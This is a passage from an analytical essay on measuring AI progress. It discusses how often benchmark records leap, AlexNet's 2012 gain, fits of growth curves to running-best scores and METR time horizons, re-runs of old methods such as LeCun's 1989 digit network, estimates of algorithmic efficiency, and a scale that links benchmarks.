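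Losing two thirds of the records at random would make steady progress look irregular. If a series improved by one point at a time, the average step between the remaining records would be three points. A third of the steps would still be one point, but about a fifth would be five points or more.

Erdil and Sevilla used the same archive, so this affects their estimate too. If records were missing at random on this scale, equal improvements would appear to vary in size by about 0.7 in natural logarithms, compared with the 1.1 they found. Missing records could explain a good part of the variation in their data, and true leaps may be rarer than one in fifty. But missing records alone would almost never produce a step ten times the typical archived one, so they cannot explain all of the variation.

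### Why one in fifty and 22% can both be right

Erdil and Sevilla found that large leaps were rare, while Ott and colleagues put more than a fifth of their curves in a group defined by a late leap. The two studies define a leap differently, which is the only reason their numbers seem to conflict.

| | Erdil and Sevilla | Ott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they count | Single improvements | Whole curves |
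| Scale | Log-odds | Share of the curve's own total gain |
| Horizontal axis | Number of records | Calendar time |
| Leap | About ten times the recent size | A steep rise after a flat stretch |
| Frequency | At most about 2% | 22% |

If each improvement has a 2% chance of being large, a curve with five improvements has about a 10% chance of containing at least one large one. More importantly, a curve doesn't need an improvement ten times the usual size to end up in the third group. If accuracy rises by one point a year for three years and then by five points, the last step is only five times the usual size, but it makes up more than 60% of the total gain. A huge first improvement followed by small ones would count as a leap by Erdil and Sevilla's definition, but it would put the curve in the group with early gains.

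Neither definition matches AI Impacts' test, which looks for jumps equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. A benchmark with a long wait followed by an ordinary improvement could fall into Ott and colleagues' third group even if the improvement was exactly on trend.

Ott and colleagues also found a slight cluster of large improvements on language benchmarks around 2018 and 2019, measured as shares of each benchmark's total progress. They thought language models might have improved quickly in those years while benchmarks still had room for gains. But researchers also created many new language benchmarks in those years, and if a benchmark's early improvements are usually its largest, the new benchmarks alone would produce some of the cluster.

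### What the archive can say about 2012

Ott and colleagues' data formally begin in 2008, but the archive holds almost nothing from before 2012, so both studies mostly describe neural networks replacing other neural networks. They cannot show how often records jumped while engineered features still outperformed neural networks, or whether the switch to neural networks was unusually abrupt.

These models allow only a rough comparison with AlexNet, which was the second improvement in the ImageNet contest's record and gained 0.57 in log-odds. Under Erdil and Sevilla's model, a second improvement at least that large should happen about one time in ten. If the ImageNet contest had behaved like a typical benchmark of the following decade, AlexNet's gain would have been large but not extraordinary. Yearly contests also merge several improvements into one step, so comparing AlexNet with an archive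 that includes papers from any month probably makes it look more unusual than it was.

### Curves fitted to the running best

Several studies from 2026 fit smooth growth curves to the best score so far, mainly to find out whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down. They show that a short series of records gives little evidence about the shape of the curve.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted three kinds of curve to the running best on five language model benchmarks, each with 7 to 10 records. The curves were a straight line, a logistic curve (which speeds up and then slows symmetrically), and a Gompertz curve (which slows more gradually). Krakauer chose between them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower, and therefore better, for curves that fit closely with few parameters.

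| Benchmark | Records | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line | Fitted ceiling of the best curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | **25.9** | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | **43.5** | – |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | **36.0** | – |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | **34.7** | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8 | **16.7** | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

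Analysts usually treat differences of less than two as too small to choose between curves. By that standard, all three curves fit the MMLU and GSM8K records about equally well. The best curve for HumanEval levels off at 104%, although scores cannot exceed 100%. Krakauer takes this as a sign that the benchmark had not yet saturated, but it also shows how poorly ten records determine a ceiling. The records clearly favour or reject a straight line only for MATH and GPQA Diamond.

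In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make a similar point about a well-known forecast from METR. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. It found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, instead of an exponential one, to the 15 record-setting models in METR's data. The curve's growth stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025, before the latest models in the data came out.

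The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison is biased towards the logistic curve because Ge and colleagues chose it to minimise the squared error in the horizon itself, which gives most weight to the newest models with the longest horizons. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which treats a doubling the same way at any length. The logistic curve also has an extra parameter, which makes a close fit easier. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not rigorous and present their fit as evidence that such forecasts are fragile.

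Their own second model supports that reading. It multiplies two logistic curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. Growth in basic ability stops accelerating in November 2024, but growth in reasoning keeps accelerating until June 2026. A different measure, Epoch AI's index, showed no slowdown. Its record rose about 15 points a year both from September 2024 to August 2025 and from then until June 2026.

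A plateau in the running best is just as hard to interpret. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons why the top models on a benchmark might score about the same. They call the benchmark saturated if the models are also near its ceiling. Otherwise they call it stagnant, and a new method could restart progress. Ott and colleagues' second group could include both kinds of benchmark.

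Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of 60 language benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models, Δ, with the uncertainty in that gap, SE:

saturation = exp(−(Δ/SE)²)

A value near 1 means the top models are nearly indistinguishable. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the uncertainty as if a test had only the square root of its number of items. If the top five models on a test of 10,000 items score from 90% down to 88%, the index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation. With the full 10,000 items, it is practically zero. When they used the full number of items across their benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same saturation level. The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't reliably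 separate saturation from stagnation.

A stricter way to compare growth curves is to fit them to earlier records and see how well they predict later ones. Epoch AI did this with eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability, including its own index and METR's time horizon. On three of the four, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted about as well, so the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break.

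The estimated slopes also depend on where analysts put the break. In an earlier fit, Epoch AI put it in April 2024 and estimated slopes of about 8 points a year before and 15 after. The later comparison between reasoning and other models gives slopes of 6 and 14.

The fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their training on this kind of work. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change in slope.

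## Re-running old methods and linking benchmarks

Published scores for old methods come from different data, computers and amounts of tuning, and no statistical model can fully correct for that. Researchers can get more comparable results by rerunning old methods under controlled conditions, as Grace proposed in 2013. They can also put several benchmarks on one scale by using systems tested on more than one of them.

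A re-run ideally changes one thing at a time. Comparing methods on the same data with the same computing budget shows how much the method affects the scores, while running one method with different budgets shows how much extra computation helps.

### LeCun's 1989 digit network, rebuilt

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. It had about 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images, each 16 pixels across. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022, and training that had taken three days on a 1989 workstation took about 90 seconds on his laptop.

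The original network misread 5.00% of its 2,007 test digits, and Karpathy's copy misread 4.09%. The two figures are close, but they come from different digits because the 1989 images seem to be lost. Karpathy instead took a random sample of MNIST digits, matching the original number, and shrank them to the old size. He also had to guess some of the design, because the paper describes the starting weights unclearly and does not explain how two of the layers were connected.

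He then added later techniques one after another, and separately tried training on more images.

| Version | Training images | Passes through the images | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 7,291 | 23 | 4.09% |
| + modern way of scoring mistakes during training | 7,291 | 23 | 4.38% |
| + modern rule for adjusting the weights | 7,291 | 23 | 3.59% |
| + training images shifted by up to a pixel | 7,291 | 60 | 2.19% |
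| + dropout and simpler units | 7,291 | 80 | 1.59% |
| Rebuilt 1989 network, more images | 50,000 | 100 | 2.74% |
| All the techniques, more images | 50,000 | – | 1.25% |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Karpathy attributed most of the last gain to dropout because the simpler units alone had made little difference.

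Together the techniques removed 61% of the errors. The extra images removed 33% of the old network's errors but only 21% of the improved network's, so the measured benefit of more data depends on whether it is added first or last. This is partly because shifting the images already imitates a larger dataset. The test set has only 2,007 digits, so chance alone moves an error rate by 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points, and the slight rise after the first change means little.

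The gain from data also includes a gain from computation. A hundred passes through 50,000 images is about 30 times as much training as the original network received, and would have taken the 1989 workstation three months. The techniques required much less extra computation, roughly quadrupling the training time to about 12 days.

LeCun's team could therefore have had most of this improvement in 1989 if somebody had told them what to do. Finding the changes themselves would have been much harder, because each experiment took days and they didn't have the 33 years of later research that Karpathy used to choose changes likely to work. After these changes, he ran out of easy improvements and concluded that further progress would need a larger network, and so a faster computer.

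### The same kind of network with more computation

Cireşan and colleagues came close to the opposite experiment in 2010, when they trained five networks of different sizes on the MNIST digits using only plain layers and ordinary back-propagation.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Training time on a graphics card | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
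| 4 | 6.7 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 115 hours | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 108 hours | 0.44% |

The largest network took five times as long to train as the smallest, and its error was 29% lower. Each row is a single training run, and the group's later networks varied by about 0.08 points from run to run, so the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. The best network would have needed roughly half a year to train on an ordinary processor, which was about 40 times slower.

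A plain network with one hidden layer had reached an error of 0.70% in 2003, so the error halved in seven years without a new kind of network. Hardware accounted for only part of the gain. Before every pass, the program rotated, stretched and bent all the training digits, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Without these distortions, a network with 12 million weights could have memorised the 60,000 images. The most important kind of distortion came from a 2003 paper, and graphics cards made it practical at this scale.

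A year later the group combined several plain networks and cut the error to 0.31%. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) reported this result in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* and noted that the last substantial improvement by anyone else had come seven years earlier. The long pause ended mainly because GPUs made much more training practical.

### How much computation an old score needs

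Another kind of re-run fixes the score and measures the computation needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a copy of AlexNet, which got a top-5 error of 20.9% on ImageNet. They then trained later networks until each did as well, and counted the arithmetic operations each needed.

| Network | Year | Saving in computation compared with AlexNet |
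|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 2018 | 25 times |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44 times |

Over seven years, the computation needed to match AlexNet's score halved about every 16 months. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become about 11 times more efficient in that time.

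This measure can rank methods differently from a SOTA curve. For example, a small version of VGG, the runner-up in the 2014 ImageNet contest, ended with a lower error rate than AlexNet but needed more computation to reach any given error rate along the way.

The figure of 44 is approximate. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its designers had stopped there, the saving would be 30 times. Networks learn in large steps at first and smaller ones later, and Hernandez and Brown made this change gradual instead of abrupt for the newer networks. This choice mattered even more, because it often let those networks reach AlexNet's accuracy with two to four times less computation, although it hardly affected their final accuracy. However, only AlexNet's designers had tuned their network for this level of performance, which probably makes the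 figure too low.

The series starts with AlexNet, so it cannot show how far AlexNet was ahead of what came before.

### Gains that grow with the budget

Recent experiments with language models suggest that the share of computation saved by some of the most important methods changes with scale, which a single figure such as 44 would not show.

Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024, from hundreds of published models, that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find those gains by experiment. They trained small models, with 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and put back older components to measure how much computation each newer one saved. Most of the newer components each saved less than half.

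The largest change was from the LSTM to the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly easy target. Multiplying the reductions from the separate changes predicts a factor of 21.7, so the effects of the changes partly overlap. For a harder target, which takes more computation, the LSTM needed 29 times as much as the Transformer.

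The growing advantage follows from how errors fall as budgets grow. For both designs, the part of the error that training can remove is roughly a power of the computation C. It is a × C^(−α) for the older method and b × C^(−β) for the newer one. Suppose the newer method matches the older one with g times less computation. Setting the two errors equal gives:

g = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, g is the same at every budget, but if β is larger, g grows with C. With hypothetical exponents of 0.06 and 0.09, g grows as the cube root of the budget, so an 8-fold saving becomes 80-fold when the budget is 1,000 times larger.

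Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to the budgets of 2023.

| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between the size of the model and the amount of text | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

The top two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, make up 88% of the total when measured logarithmically. When the researchers reversed most of the design changes made after the first Transformers, errors fell with increasing computation at almost the same rate as before, so those changes seem to help about equally at any scale.

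The measured rate of progress can therefore depend on which model researchers choose as the baseline. Suppose developers keep one Transformer design and only increase the budget every year. Its efficiency would seem to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with a more ordinary Transformer.

The extrapolation is the weak part of this work, so the figure of 352 is much less reliable than the finding that the gap widens within the measured range. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, and the 2023 budget was about 10^22. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the method as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". An earlier version of the paper put the total above 20,000, though for a budget nearly eight times as large. LSTMs might also do better at large scales if they were tuned as carefully as Transformers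 have been.

Progress may also have come from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one publicly documented way of building a language model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained a model on every combination and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In their largest training runs, which used 10^19 operations, the newest text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and the newest model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

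The two savings would multiply to a factor of 44 if they were independent. But Patel and Han measured a combined saving of 1.57 times per year, which compounds to only about 15 times over six years. Their ranking of the text collections also depends on the test. The Pile is more varied than the 2019 collection but did worse, probably because legal opinions and computer code help little with general multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han expect careful filtering of text to matter less for large models, and they think better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible.

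Statistical estimates from published models are even less certain. According to Epoch AI, they range from needing about 1.1 times less computation each year to needing 300 times less. Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online post, compares three sources that all estimate that the computation needed halves about every six to eight months, but notes that two of them are about training a model and the third is about running one.

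### Ideas, computation or data in 2012

Nobody appears to have measured how much more computation or data 2011 methods would have needed to match AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown believed that AlexNet saved much computation compared with scaling up earlier systems, but they did not try to estimate the saving because it was too hard to test.

New data can't explain the fall in error between the 2011 and 2012 contests, because the number of training images stayed about the same. AlexNet probably still needed a large dataset to win. In object detection experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, a network with AlexNet's design did not clearly beat engineered features until it was trained on more images.

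AlexNet's basic design was more than twenty years old, but it also used some newer ideas, including dropout, the simpler units and randomly shifted training images. In Karpathy's rebuild, the same three techniques cut the error from 3.59% to 1.59%. Their effect on large photographs could be quite different, but this result makes it hard to believe that ideas contributed nothing.

Computation is the most likely thing to have changed suddenly. LeCun credited a fast program for graphics cards, and the MNIST results of 2010 support him. If, to take an invented example, each tenfold increase in computation removed 10% of an engineered method's errors and 30% of a neural network's, a sudden increase in computation could produce a leap from a network that had been improving steadily.

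| Computation | Engineered method | Neural network | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 36.0% | 56.0% | 36.0% |
| 100 | 32.4% | 39.2% | 32.4% |
| 1,000 | 29.2% | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| 4,000 | 27.4% | 22.1% | 22.1% |

If budgets grow tenfold at regular intervals, the record falls by 4.0, 3.6 and then 5.0 points, and the switch to neural networks is barely visible. But if graphics cards multiply the budget by 40, from 100 to 4,000, the record falls by 10.3 points in one step. The network is the same in both cases, and it had looked clearly worse than the engineered method at every budget available before the jump.

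The leap in 2012 therefore most plausibly came from a sudden increase in usable computation, applied to an old design that gained more from it than its rivals did. Newer training techniques and a large dataset helped the network use that computation. If so, no single share of the leap can be attributed to computation, because how much the computation helped depended on the method.

An experiment could test this account by training a 2011 engineered method, a convolutional network from the 1990s and AlexNet on different fractions of ImageNet, each with several computing budgets. If the engineered method's error fell more slowly than AlexNet's as their budgets grew, that would support the account. If it fell just as fast, AlexNet's advantage would have to come from something else.

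The main difficulty would be tuning the old and new methods fairly. Thousands of people now know how to train a convolutional network well, while few still work on the features that won in 2010 and 2011. A modern team would also know in advance which network settings succeed, as Karpathy did. For some entries the original program may no longer exist, and a description of a few pages leaves out choices that affect the score. A careful re-run could probably show how well an old method can perform, but it would be weaker evidence of how well people at the time could have made it perform.

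### Why a long curve has to join short ones

Even when old methods are re-run on it, a benchmark can measure little further progress once the best systems make almost no mistakes. Researchers then move on to a harder test. By Hernandez and Brown's count, programs took 15 years to reach the human level on MNIST and seven on ImageNet, but only nine months on the GLUE language tests. A curve that covers decades therefore has to combine several benchmarks.

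Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with a model similar to those that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each AI system has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A system whose ability C equals the difficulty D scores 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises with ability. The formula is equivalent to log(score/(1 − score)) = α(C − D), so ability is linear in the log-odds of a correct answer.

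Suppose people have tested three systems on two benchmarks. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the old one has a difficulty of 0.

| System | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | Not tested | 1 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

P was tested only on the old benchmark and R only on the new one, and both scored 73%. Q was tested on both, and its log-odds were 2 on the old benchmark and −1 on the new one, so the new one is harder by 3. A score of 73% corresponds to log-odds of 1, which gives P an ability of 1 on the old benchmark's scale. R's ability on the same scale is 1 + 3 = 4, so R is 3 units ahead of P.

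This calculation links the two benchmarks through Q alone. If Q were unusually good at the new kind of task and scored 50%, the new benchmark would seem harder by only 2, and R's lead over P would shrink from 3 to 2. The result also depends on the new benchmark's slope. If the slope were 2, R's ability would be 3 instead of 4, and one shared system isn't enough to tell which slope is right. A reliable link needs several shared systems with different strengths.

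Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with three scores or fewer. Since the formula depends only on differences, they gave one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to fix the scale. The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

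A single ability score hides differences between models. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The estimates are also least reliable at the frontier. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is hard to estimate, and probably overestimated, because few models do well on them.

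### Looking for a speed-up on the linked scale

Linking benchmarks on one scale lets researchers look for changes in the rate of progress that no single benchmark lasts long enough to show. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the best models' abilities over time, estimating from the data where the lines met. They met in April 2024, and progress was 1.95 times as fast afterward.

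They also tested the procedure on simulated data in which progress never sped up. It still reported a doubling of speed 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on how noisy the data were and how long a period they covered. A break found this way therefore warrants further investigation but doesn't prove a change. The same caution applies to drawing two lines through a reconstructed curve and finding that they meet near 2012.

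Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it covers models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Each update refits the whole scale, so new results can change the scores of old models.

Later checks also found a speed-up in 2024, but its size is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% speed-up for the index but only 40% for METR's time horizon, where it came in October. Epoch AI also warns that the three measures that sped up in its comparison of growth curves mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which suits them to the training reasoning models receive, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

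By late 2026, the top scores on the index were well above GPT-5's. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November then reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and gave GPT-6 Astra 169 instead of 166. The difference probably reflects new results and a new fit.

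A rise from 150 to 174 in the 15 months after GPT-5's release is about 19 points a year, somewhat faster than the 15 points a year up to June 2026. One new record is not enough to establish another change of slope. A high score also doesn't guarantee success at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

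### Joining digits, small photographs and ImageNet

The same approach could in principle join MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet into one curve from the 1990s through 2012, but it would need systems with scores on at least two of the three. Such scores are easy to get for language models, because researchers can test one trained model on any number of benchmarks. An image classifier of that period had to be trained from scratch on each benchmark's categories, so researchers could reuse a method across benchmarks but not a trained classifier. Researchers also tended to specialise, and scores for the same method on several of these benchmarks were uncommon before 2012.

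The committee of convolutional networks that Cireşan and colleagues described in February 2012 is one of the exceptions. Its error was 0.23% on MNIST and 11.21% on CIFAR-10. The log-odds of a correct answer are therefore 6.1 and 2.1, so if both benchmarks have a slope of 1, CIFAR-10 is about 4 units harder.

That difference may hold only for convolutional networks. The support vector machine that reached 0.56% error on MNIST in 2002 has log-odds of 5.2, so the link predicts an error of about 24% on CIFAR-10. A similar machine working directly on the pixels of photographs would almost certainly do much worse. Digits in MNIST are centred and have a plain background, while objects in photographs vary in position, size and lighting. A convolutional network can cope with some of that variation, unlike a method that compares images pixel by pixel. If all the links came from neural networks, the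 joined curve would make methods of this kind look better at labelling photographs than they were.

To link two benchmarks soundly, researchers would therefore need scores on both from engineered methods as well as neural ones, with the same rules for tuning and extra data. Most of those scores don't exist, but researchers could get them by re-running the old methods. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small enough for a modern laptop, and a university group could handle ImageNet. Running half a dozen methods from before 2013 on all three would be enough for a first estimate of how much the benchmarks differ in difficulty and whether a single ability score can describe both kinds of method.
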